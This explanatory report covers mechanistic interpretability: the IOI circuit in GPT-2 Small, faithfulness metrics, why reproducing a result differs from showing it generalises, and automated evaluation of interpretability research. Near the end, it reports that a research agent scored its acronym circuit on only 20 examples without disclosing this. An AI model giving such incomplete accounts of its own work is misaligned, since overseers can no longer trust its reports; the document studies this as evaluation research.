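# Checking that a mechanistic interpretability finding generalises, as distinct from checking the experiment's result

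## What a mechanistic finding is and how one is produced

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. A behavioural test records only which outputs follow from which inputs. In mechanistic work, researchers also read the numbers that pass between the network's parts, change some of them and measure the effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's roots to studies from the 1980s of how networks represent concepts. The field took its present shape around 2020, when researchers began to describe image models as interpretable features joined into "circuits", and it soon expanded to language models.

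A mechanistic finding is a general claim about a model's internal structure, such as "these components carry out this task". It rests on one or more results, each of which is what one experiment measured on one model, with one set of inputs and one analysis procedure. Checking a result (result verification) means confirming that the researchers ran the experiment as they describe it and that it yields the outcome they report. Because the finding is broader, it needs a separate check that it holds in settings the experiment did not cover (generalisation verification). Both checks require some knowledge of what the components are and what researchers do to them.

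### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The transformer has a stack of layers, and each layer in turn adds to that vector.

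Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: it gives each position up to and including its own a weight, and copies a transformed version of what it finds at the heavily weighted positions into its own. Researchers say that the head "attends to" those positions. An MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) moves nothing between positions and applies the same nonlinear transformation to each one separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, layer ℓ computes

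h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h is the residual stream and Attn is the sum of the layer's heads. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

The additions make the architecture convenient to study. The final vector equals the initial one plus everything the heads and MLP blocks added, so a researcher can single out one contribution and ask what the output would be without it.

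### What researchers do to the parts

The most direct way to test a component's role is ablation, in which the researcher removes the component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to its average over a set of inputs, or to the value it took on another input. Activation patching generalises the last option. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, stores an internal value, runs the model on a second prompt with the stored value in place of the original, and measures how the output changes. Path patching is a finer version that replaces the value only along chosen connections between components, which separates a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through other components.

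With enough of these interventions, a researcher can propose a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. The researcher can run the circuit on its own by ablating everything outside it.

Another common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, since later layers may ignore it and the probe may be relying on a correlate such as word frequency.

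Another difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders address this. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a vector of internal values h as h ≈ Dz. The columns of D form a large dictionary of directions, called features, and the entries of z give the strength of each. The standard training objective adds a penalty on the size of z to the reconstruction error, so only a few features are active on any one input. After training, researchers, or language models they use, name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

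A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal values to change its behaviour. To build one for refusal, they average the internal values over prompts the model refuses and subtract the average over matched prompts it answers. They then add a multiple of the difference to the internal values while the model runs. If refusals become more frequent, the direction has a causal influence on refusal, but Barez and colleagues warn that it may act through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use.

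### A worked example: indirect object identification

The standard example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and about 117 million parameters, which is very small by present standards. Automated procedures now do much of the searching that these researchers did by hand, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) builds circuits out of single neurons. But the task they studied is still used constantly. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts it among the most studied in the field, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token and the prompts vary in controlled ways.

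The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, which appears once, rather than "John", the subject, which appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, such as "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave a OBJECT to A", with the two opening names in either order. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of common words. Each name, place and object is one token long.

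They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a prompt with exactly that average difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John" (e to the power 3.56). The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because much of the rest went to words other than the two names, which the logit difference does not include.

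One simple way to solve the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim to have found a circuit that implements this procedure. They found it by working backwards from the output. For each of the 144 heads, they replaced the head's value at the final position with its value on a copy of the sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the change reach the output directly, without passing through other heads, and measured how the logit difference changed. A handful of heads in the last few layers had large effects. Patching three of them greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching two others greatly increased it.

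Next, the researchers asked what the three helpful heads do. These heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. To test whether the heads copy what they attend to, the researchers fed names through the heads' weights and checked whether the same name appeared among the top five predictions. It did in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers therefore called the three heads "name mover heads".

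The researchers repeated the search one step back and found four heads that influence where the name movers attend, directing them to Mary and away from John. These heads send two kinds of signal, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. Inverting only the position signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured John. Inverting only the name signal reduced it to 1.77, so position evidently matters more. Another step back led to the heads that detect the repeated name. The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, given here with their roles in the Mary and John sentence.

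| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the position just after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route, which depends on the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass the signal on and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
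| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

The last group, the backup heads, was unexpected. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They kept eight of these other heads, all above a 2% effect threshold that they call arbitrary, and report that the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. The count of 26 heads therefore depends partly on that threshold. The groups are also less uniform than their names suggest. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers, and the researchers describe one of the duplicate token heads and two of the induction heads as "fuzzy".

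### Scoring the circuit

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it and measured the logit difference again. Setting the heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces each head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. The reference prompts used the same templates with three different names (A, B and C), so that no name repeats and no single answer is correct. Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, which is half the solution. They averaged within each template to keep the sentence's grammar intact.

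Run this way, the circuit had a logit difference of 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of it. Later work quotes the 87% figure, which measures faithfulness, or how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit preserves when everything outside it is ablated.

Later papers mostly express faithfulness as a ratio with a baseline. In the version that Mueller and colleagues adopt, with G for the full model,

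f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure of behaviour, for instance the average logit difference. m(G) is its value for the intact model, m(C) its value when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, and m(∅) its value for the "empty circuit", with all components ablated. The denominator is the total behaviour to be explained, and the numerator is the amount that the circuit restores. If the intact model scores 4.0, the empty circuit 1.0 and the circuit 3.4, then f = (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. The plain quotient 3.4 / 4.0 would give 0.85, which overstates the circuit's contribution because it includes the score that remains when all components are ablated. The 87% for IOI is such a quotient, and it equals f only if the empty circuit scores zero.

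An f of 1 means the circuit matches the model on m, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. Values can also fall below 0 or exceed 1. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) explains that values can exceed 1 because some heads make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports an f of 0.20 for one kind of garden-path sentence (a sentence that tempts the reader into a wrong first parse) and 3.48 for another.

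A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that the circuit is the right one. Wang and colleagues tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) makes the general point that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, but gives little evidence of how much the intact model depends on it.

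To address this problem, Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the removal should affect both equally. It did for random sets and for whole groups of heads, where the naive circuit plainly failed. A search for the worst case then found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, or 87% of the original logit difference. This figure measures how incomplete the circuit can look and is unrelated to the earlier 87%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit fails the hardest tests.

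They also used the account to predict an error. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should make it err more often. With an extra sentence mentioning Mary, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. This is decent evidence that duplicate detection matters, though the researchers add that they do not fully understand what the heads do on such prompts, which lie outside the distribution they analysed.

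The main IOI result, 26 heads and 87%, comes from an experiment that held the following fixed:

- One trained model, GPT-2 Small. A preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 Medium again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the output, but some of them did not attend to the two names.
- Fifteen sentence templates, filled with English first names and a short list of places and objects.
- One kind of ablation, which replaced the outputs of attention heads with their averages over three-name prompts and left the MLP blocks running. The circuit's score is sensitive to such choices, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) later found. The MLP blocks are not idle, either: with all of them ablated except the first, the model can no longer do the task.
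- One measure, the logit difference between the two names, averaged over all prompts.

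## Two different things to verify, and why the first does not give the second

A measurement such as the one Wang and colleagues made on the IOI circuit has four ingredients: a model, a set of inputs, an intervention and a measure. One can write its value as

Q(model, inputs, intervention, measure)

In their main result, the model is GPT-2 Small, the inputs are prompts from 15 templates, the intervention is mean ablation of every head outside the circuit, and the measure is the circuit's logit difference as a fraction of the full model's, which is 0.87.

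Result verification is a check on one such value. The claim is that Q equals 0.87 with those four ingredients, give or take sampling error, and another researcher can settle it with the same model, code and templates. Generalisation verification is a check on Q over a stated range of settings. That range is the finding's scope, and a claim about it can take several forms:

- Q is at least 0.8 at every setting in the scope.
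- Q is at least 0.8 at nine settings out of ten.
- Q averages at least 0.8 over the scope.

The threshold of 0.8 is only an example. The form of the claim matters more, because it determines what would count against it. A single bad setting refutes a claim about every setting but may not refute the other two forms. A claim about an average also needs weights for how common each setting is. A sentence like "GPT-2 Small solves IOI with these 26 heads" doesn't specify the form, the threshold or the weights.

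Knowing Q at one setting tells a researcher little about its value elsewhere. Conversely, if someone finds a bug in the code, the finding loses its support but may still be true, and another team may later produce good evidence for it.

### The same distinction in other sciences

Other sciences have names for this distinction. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes between reproducing another researcher's computational results from the same data and replicating a study to test its inferences. The press release, *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), describes replication as getting consistent results on the same question with different data. A third term, generalisability, refers to whether results apply in contexts or populations that differ from the original ones.

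Reproduction is a form of result verification, while generalisation verification checks generalisability. Replication can belong to either, depending on what "different data" means. If a team generates 10,000 new prompts from the 15 IOI templates, the four ingredients of Q stay the same, so the team has estimated the same quantity again. Writing new templates changes the inputs, so the team would then be measuring a different Q.

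Social scientists distinguish internal validity, which is whether the treatment caused the effect in the experiment, from external validity, which is whether the causal relationship holds across other persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* takes this definition of external validity from the 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell. AHRQ's *External validity* gives an older one from Campbell and Stanley (1963), which mentions populations, treatment variables and measurement variables. These lists match the ingredients of Q fairly well.

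| Ingredient of Q | Counterpart in a social experiment | Value in the IOI study | An example of a variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Persons | GPT-2 Small | The same architecture trained from other starting weights |
| Inputs | Settings | 15 templates with English first names | Sentences in another language |
| Intervention | Treatments | Mean ablation of heads | Replacing each head's output with its value on one other prompt |
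| Measure | Outcomes | Logit difference | Probability of the right name |

Internal validity is unusually easy to get in interpretability. A patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, but a researcher can run the same network twice on the same prompt and change a single internal value between runs. Any difference in the output then comes from that change, but the meaning of the change remains uncertain. For example, a researcher who sets a head's output to zero may also remove a constant that later components rely on. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by using averages instead of zeros. An experiment can therefore reproduce exactly even though the researchers misread what their intervention did.

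### Why more prompts do not replace more models

A very large number of prompts cannot make up for testing only one model, even though prompts are much easier to produce than trained models. A short calculation shows why.

Suppose the aim is to estimate the average score, μ, over some population of models. The score of model i on prompt j is

score(i, j) = μ + a(i) + e(i, j)

where a(i) is the distance of model i's own average from μ, and e(i, j) is the further deviation on that particular prompt. A researcher picks M models at random and tests each on N fresh prompts. The overall average then contains M model deviations and M × N prompt deviations. Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n, so

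variance of the average = σ²(model)/M + σ²(prompt)/(MN)

The standard error is the square root of the sum of the terms, and the number of prompts appears only in the last term. In an invented example, standard deviations of 0.2 between models and 0.4 between prompts give variances of 0.04 and 0.16.

| Models | Prompts per model | Measurements in all | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
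| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.0416 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0400 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.0222 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 100 | 900 | 0.0046 | 0.07 |

With one model, using a hundred times as many prompts changes almost nothing. One measurement on each of nine models gives more information about the population than 10,000 measurements on one model, even though results in this example vary twice as much across prompts as across models.

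The usual error bar hides the problem because a researcher who tests one model sees only the variation between prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the researcher reports a standard error of 0.4/√10,000 = 0.004. That figure is correct for the experiment's result, which is the model's own average on such prompts, but it is fifty times too small for the population of models. A better analysis of the same data can't fix this, because data from one model contain no information about σ(model).

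Nine models also give a precise estimate of only the average. A tenth model would still typically differ from that average by about 0.2, so a small standard error is not enough to support a claim about every model or about one particular new model.

The same reasoning applies to the 15 templates used to generate the 100,000 IOI prompts. If the circuit works better on some templates than on others, the relevant sample size for a claim about English sentences in general is closer to 15 than to 100,000.

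### Evidence that fits several explanations

Sampling error is part of the difficulty, but even with perfect measurements, the evidence may fit several explanations that agree on everything tested and differ elsewhere. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analyse this problem in the terms of causal inference and argue that interpretability researchers should state their claims in those terms.

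They start with the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the researcher's question. If the question is how a language model handles sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative, one estimand is how well a classifier can read sentiment from the model's internal values. Another is how much the model's output changes when someone alters those values. A high number for one doesn't imply a high number for the other.

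Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal ladder to sort estimands by the evidence they require. The lowest rung is association. In their example, a linear probe trained on the values at layer 12 predicts the sentiment of new texts with 92% accuracy. This supports the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes sentiment or that the model uses the information.

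The middle rung is intervention. In the sentiment example, a researcher would shift the layer-12 values along the probe's direction and measure whether the model's continuations become more positive on average. If they do, changing those values changes the tone under the conditions tested. Other mechanisms may produce the same effect, and the shift may not work on other kinds of text.

Counterfactuals are at the top and concern a single case. The model wrote a negative continuation of one review, and the question is whether that continuation would have been positive if the layer-12 values had been different. Pearl's procedure is to infer the background factors that produced the actual run, change the variable of interest, and compute the outcome with those factors held fixed.

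Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an older language model. A linear probe can read parts of speech from BERT with over 97% accuracy, but when Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that such probes use, the model predicted words almost as well as before.

The distinction between intervention and counterfactual is less clear for a neural network than for a patient. Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching performs only the middle step of Pearl's procedure. But with random sampling switched off, the input and the weights determine everything a network does, so a researcher can rerun the network on the same review with one internal value changed and see how the output differs. For raw internal values, that looks like a genuine counterfactual. A concept such as sentiment is harder, because someone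 must decide what to hold fixed while sentiment changes, such as the topic, formality or length. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

Their idea of an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart, matters more for generalisation. A quantity is identifiable when the evidence singles out one such class, even if the class still contains several hypotheses. In their example, if the variations in the data always change sentiment and topic together, no method can recover the two separately from those data.

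If the probe's training texts are all either glowing film reviews or angry complaints about airlines, the probe's direction might track sentiment or it might track topic. Both hypotheses predict the same output on every text in the collection. Re-running the experiment, or adding more film reviews and airline complaints of the same kind, will therefore give 92% whichever hypothesis is true. Distinguishing them requires a text on which their predictions differ, such as an angry film review, and any such text lies outside the original setting.

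More generally, verifying the result does not verify the finding, because all the hypotheses in the class agree on the result and disagree about the settings to which the finding is supposed to extend. In IOI, for example, the 13-head circuit looked at least as good as the 26-head one on faithfulness alone, and a difference appeared only when Wang and colleagues removed further heads. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a more general result by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

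Some uses don't require a researcher to narrow the class down to one hypothesis. According to Joshi and colleagues, a binary classifier requires only internal values that keep the two groups linearly separable, steering requires the right subspace (a set of directions taken together), and editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual components. Some researchers go further and think success on a well-chosen practical task is enough evidence, whatever the underlying explanation.

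### How often the wording exceeds the method

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often interpretability papers make claims on a higher rung than their methods support. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. For each claim, an annotator recorded the rung of the method and of the wording. For example, probing counts as association and patching as intervention. Because few papers state an estimand, the annotator judged the wording mostly by its verbs. "Predicts" counts as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual.

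Of the 185 claims that received a score, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 had a gap of two, so 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the gaps. Papers that search for circuits had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, 35%.

These numbers are rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, annotated the claims under human oversight, and the fact-check against the original papers covered only 43 of the 186 claims. Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, classify every claim again from identical instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. Agreement on the method's rung was 0.66.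 On the claim's rung it was 0.56, below the threshold, and all seven models agreed on only 34% of the claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the models. Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in 42% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt rather than in the original interactive session.

Using verbs as a proxy for claims is an even weaker point. Many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can decode something, and "the circuit" can simply be a name for the circuit they found. Twelve of the 99 gaps come only from such conventions, and excluding them lowers the rate to 47%. The annotators also scored hedged claims ("may encode") as if they were unhedged. Joshi and colleagues are also inconsistent about the key verb, "encodes". They put it on the top rung in their instructions to the annotators, but list "X encodes Y" under association in their checklist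 for other researchers.

They stress that the study measures how a reader could interpret the wording, not whether the findings are true, and they ask others not to cite the rate as evidence against the field. That seems right, since no one tested any of the 186 claims in a new setting. The pilot is decent evidence that published wording is a poor guide to what researchers have established, but it does not estimate how many findings fail to generalise.

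### Carrying a result over to a new mix of inputs

Causal inference also has a theory, called transportability, of when a result from one setting applies in another. Joshi and colleagues explain it with the example of a steering vector that makes GPT-4 more honest on one set of prompts. Someone who wants to use the vector has to ask whether it works on other prompts, on other models and in conditions nobody tested during development. Joshi and colleagues add that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted the theory's tools.

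In the simplest case, the new setting contains the same types of input in different proportions. If Q(t) is the value for inputs of type t, and P(t) is the share of that type in the new setting, then

Q(new setting) = Σ P(t) × Q(t), summed over all types t

As an invented example, suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 on short prompts and 0.3 on long ones. The researchers' test set is 90% short and 10% long, so they measure

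0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

The circuit then goes into use where 20% of prompts are short and 80% are long:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

Both measurements are correct, and both are of the same circuit in the same model. A second team could re-run the original experiment, confirm 0.84 and still have no warning of the drop to 0.42. Anyone could have predicted that drop before deployment from the separate values, 0.9 and 0.3, but not from the average of 0.84 alone.

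The formula assumes that the types capture every difference between the settings that affects Q, so that short prompts in the new setting behave like short prompts in the old one. It also assumes that every type in the new setting occurs in the old one, because it has no value for a type that nobody measured. Faithfulness is a ratio, so the plain weighted average is exact only if the denominator of f, the amount of behaviour to be explained, is the same for each type.

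Generalising to a different model is harder than generalising to a new mix of inputs. Changing the proportions of inputs changes only the weights, not any Q(t). In a different model the values of Q(t) may differ, and reweighting cannot correct for that. A researcher would need to know which properties of a model determine Q, and how.

### Why there is no agreed method

The variance formula assumed that someone picks models at random from a population. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), the cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out that interpretability researchers have not defined that population. Trott describes a model instance as a combination of architecture, starting weights and training data. All three influence what a network learns, but there is no principled account of what a representative sample of these combinations would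 be. The population could be every transformer that someone might train, every English-language model that now exists, or every retraining of GPT-2 Small, and σ(model) would differ between these populations.

The available models are also not a random sample of any of these. As Trott notes, companies and laboratories mostly build them for their own commercial or research purposes, not to cover the space of possible models. Many share architectures and training text, so their deviations from the average are probably correlated. Nobody knows the true correlation, but in the example with nine models, a correlation of 0.5 between any two of them would raise the standard error from 0.07 to 0.15. The nine would then estimate the average less precisely than two independent models would.

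Even when a researcher has a second model, it is unclear what would count as finding the same mechanism in it. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model track noun phrases. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect those two heads to do the same job if the model is retrained from new starting weights. The claim as written therefore cannot generalise, but a broader claim might, such as one about what the heads do or how deep in the model they appear. Trott proposes five such kinds of correspondence between models.

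Sun and Toneva say that the field has "no precise notion of a valid interpretation" and propose a numerical test. They count two explanations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To apply this definition, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then check whether a model's internal values are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models share a mechanism, the variant and the other model should each be closer about half the time, and the score is 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

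Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on small, hand-built transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Some sort the list and others count duplicates. Sorting models scored 0.43 on average against models that sort in a different way, and 0.01 against models that count. On IOI, they compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, a family of open models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This matches earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia. However, two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, and they can only guess why.

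This is a promising start, but a score such as 0.43 measures a degree of similarity, so someone must still choose a cut-off between "same" and "different" for each purpose. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat whether conclusions transfer between model families as an open question. They observe that most researchers study only transformers and so cannot tell which observations are specific to that design.

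Another limitation of the IOI test is that Sun and Toneva needed to know the circuit already to make variants of a model without disturbing it. They took the circuit from earlier studies of both families. One of their stated hopes is that researchers could interpret a small model and apply the explanation to a large one that is too difficult to analyse, but this saves little work if the comparison first requires the large model's circuit.

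### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of science call this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. LaFollette and Shanks raised it in 1996 as an objection to drawing conclusions about humans from animal experiments. An experiment on rats is informative about humans only if the relevant mechanisms are similar enough in both. But establishing that similarity seems to require studying the mechanism in humans, which would make the rat experiment unnecessary.

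Daniel Steel replied in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) that researchers need some knowledge of the target but far less than a full study of it. In his method, comparative process tracing, researchers work out the whole mechanism in the animal, identify the stages at which the two species are most likely to differ in ways that matter, and compare only those. Late stages are especially useful to compare because an early difference can affect the outcome only through them. If a late stage matches, researchers can skip many of the earlier ones.

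Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews Steel's book with language models in mind and suggests that many of the field's difficulties are questions about the limits of extrapolation. For IOI, Steel's strategy would mean starting with the heads that write the answer, before the circuit's other stages. Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium was roughly this kind of comparison, with mixed results.

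Steel's reply works best where researchers already know which stages tend to differ. Biologists have a long record of comparisons between species to draw on, but interpretability researchers have very little of such a record. Networks also have redundant routes, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, so a matching late stage does not guarantee that all upstream effects pass through it.

Unlike toxicologists, interpretability researchers can often run the full experiment on the target, since no ethical rule forbids ablating heads in a larger model. The circle matters most when the target model's weights are secret, the model is too big for the method, or it doesn't exist yet. Where the target is accessible, automated tools might map the circuit afresh in each new model, arguably making extrapolation unnecessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes models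 alike to make sense of the many resulting circuits.

### Describing one model

A more basic objection is that a study may aim only to describe one model. Trott draws on an old distinction in psychology between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. Someone who maps a circuit in GPT-2 Small may not need a representative sample of networks, just as a biographer does not need a representative sample of people.

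Trott accepts that purely idiographic work need not generalise to other models. But he argues that interpretability as a whole does not look idiographic, since prominent researchers aim to find circuits that recur across networks. He also quotes Olah and colleagues (2020) on feasibility: if circuits recur, researchers can build a catalogue that applies to many models. If they mostly do not, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

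This answer is good for the field as a whole but weaker for any particular study. A company may legitimately want to know only how its own deployed model handles medical questions, and then M = 1 is the entire population. But restricting the claim to one model settles only the first ingredient of Q. The company will still want the explanation to hold for questions outside the test set, and the explanation should not depend on one choice of ablation or measure. Even a descriptive claim about GPT-2 Small covers more sentences than 15 templates can produce.

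## Re-running the experiment: what reproduction establishes

The most direct way to verify a result is to repeat the experiment. A checker can recompute the reported numbers from saved outputs, rerun the original code, or write new code from the published description. Recomputing from saved outputs exposes a wrong average but not a fault in the run that produced the outputs. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which describes a system for testing claims in research that AI agents write, notes that when its own checks replay stored evidence, they test a recorded computation, not a fresh run. Rerunning the code also exposes missing files and unstable results. New code can reveal that the original program did not do what the researchers described.

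Peer reviewers rarely have time for any of this, but AI agents (language models that write and run code over many steps) can now do much of it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and social science. For each task, an agent received a paper's code, data and README file and had to reproduce the paper's results. The best agent solved all 39 tasks, and the next four solved 38 each. In a small randomised experiment, people who worked with an agent reproduced papers about twice as fast as people who worked alone. However, someone had already confirmed that the code for all 39 tasks would run.

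### How MechEvalAgent works

Interpretability code often fails to meet that condition. The best evidence comes from Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, who built an automated evaluator called MechEvalAgent and applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten of each kind:

- **Replications.** An AI research agent received the goal and hypothesis of a known study, such as the IOI circuit, and ran its own experiments to test the hypothesis.
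- **Open-ended projects.** The research agent received a question without an established answer, such as how a model represents sarcasm or recovers the intended word from a misspelling.
- **Human-written repositories.** These hold the code of ten existing projects by human researchers, including a method for editing facts in GPT models and a study of how models track what fictional characters believe.

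AI therefore produced 20 of the 30 outputs, so the overall failure rates mostly describe agent-written research, not the published literature.

MechEvalAgent is a set of agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agents use a project's plan, report, code, data and code guide to fill in three checklists of pass-or-fail items.

The coherence checklist has nine items. Five are about whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code carries out the plan, whether the effects are large enough to matter, whether the researchers justify their choices, and whether they report statistical uncertainty. The other four are about whether a research agent followed its instructions, and they do not apply to the human-written projects.

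Reproducibility has 11 items. One agent runs the code block by block and looks for errors. Another starts a fresh session and tries to redo the experiment from the plan and the code guide. It has no access to the report, so it cannot copy the published numbers. A third agent compares the new numbers and conclusions with the originals, allowing the numbers to differ by up to 5%.

Generalisability has only three items. An agent reads the repository and tests the finding on a new model and on new data, with up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset. If the project proposes a new method, the agent also tries it on a similar task. One successful example is enough to pass each item.

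Bai and colleagues ran the whole evaluation three times on every project. An item counted as passed only if it passed in all three runs.

### What failed

Of the 30 projects, 24 (80%) had at least one coherence failure, 28 (93.3%) at least one reproducibility failure, and 3 (10%) at least one generalisability failure.

The item on statistical uncertainty explains the coherence figure. Exactly 80% of projects failed this item, so every project with a coherence failure lacked adequate error bars or significance tests. All 20 agent-written projects failed it, compared with four of the ten human-written ones.

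The reproducibility figure combines very different problems, as the failure rates for individual items show.

| Checklist item | Projects that failed |
|---|---|
| Code runs without error | 73.3% |
| Code correctly implements the computation described | 66.7% |
| No block of code merely repeats another | 63.3% |
| Every block contributes to the project's goal | 36.7% |
| Replicated numbers are within 5% of the originals | 36.7% |
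| Replicated conclusions match the originals | 3.3% |
| Finding holds in at least one example on a new model | 10.0% |
| Finding holds in at least one example on new data | 3.3% |
| New method works in at least one example on a similar task | 3.3% |

The first four items concern code quality. Some of these failures are serious, such as a wrong formula for a metric, but others are only untidy programming. Research agents often hit an error early, such as an array shape mismatch, and fix it in a later block. Without the four code items, the share of projects with a reproducibility failure would be between 37% and 43%.

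The two items on replicated numbers and conclusions are closest to what this report calls result verification. In 11 of the 30 projects, the numbers were more than 5% off in at least one run, but the conclusions changed in only one project. So the 93.3% does not mean that nearly all the reported results were wrong.

The human-written projects had similar problems. One, on removing concepts from language models, reported tests with probes and adversarial attacks, but its repository had no code for either. The study of characters' beliefs included a notebook that would not open because of a missing bracket. Each fault prevents someone from checking part of a study, but neither is evidence against the findings.

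### The acronym circuit and the IOI replication

One replication task involved a circuit that completes three-letter acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". The research agent scored its circuit with a correlation between logits and reported 0.66. When MechEvalAgent redid the experiment, it found an overlapping circuit but a correlation of 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three runs. The research agent had scored only the first 20 examples without saying so in its report, while MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and scored the full dataset. The human judge had not noticed any problem.

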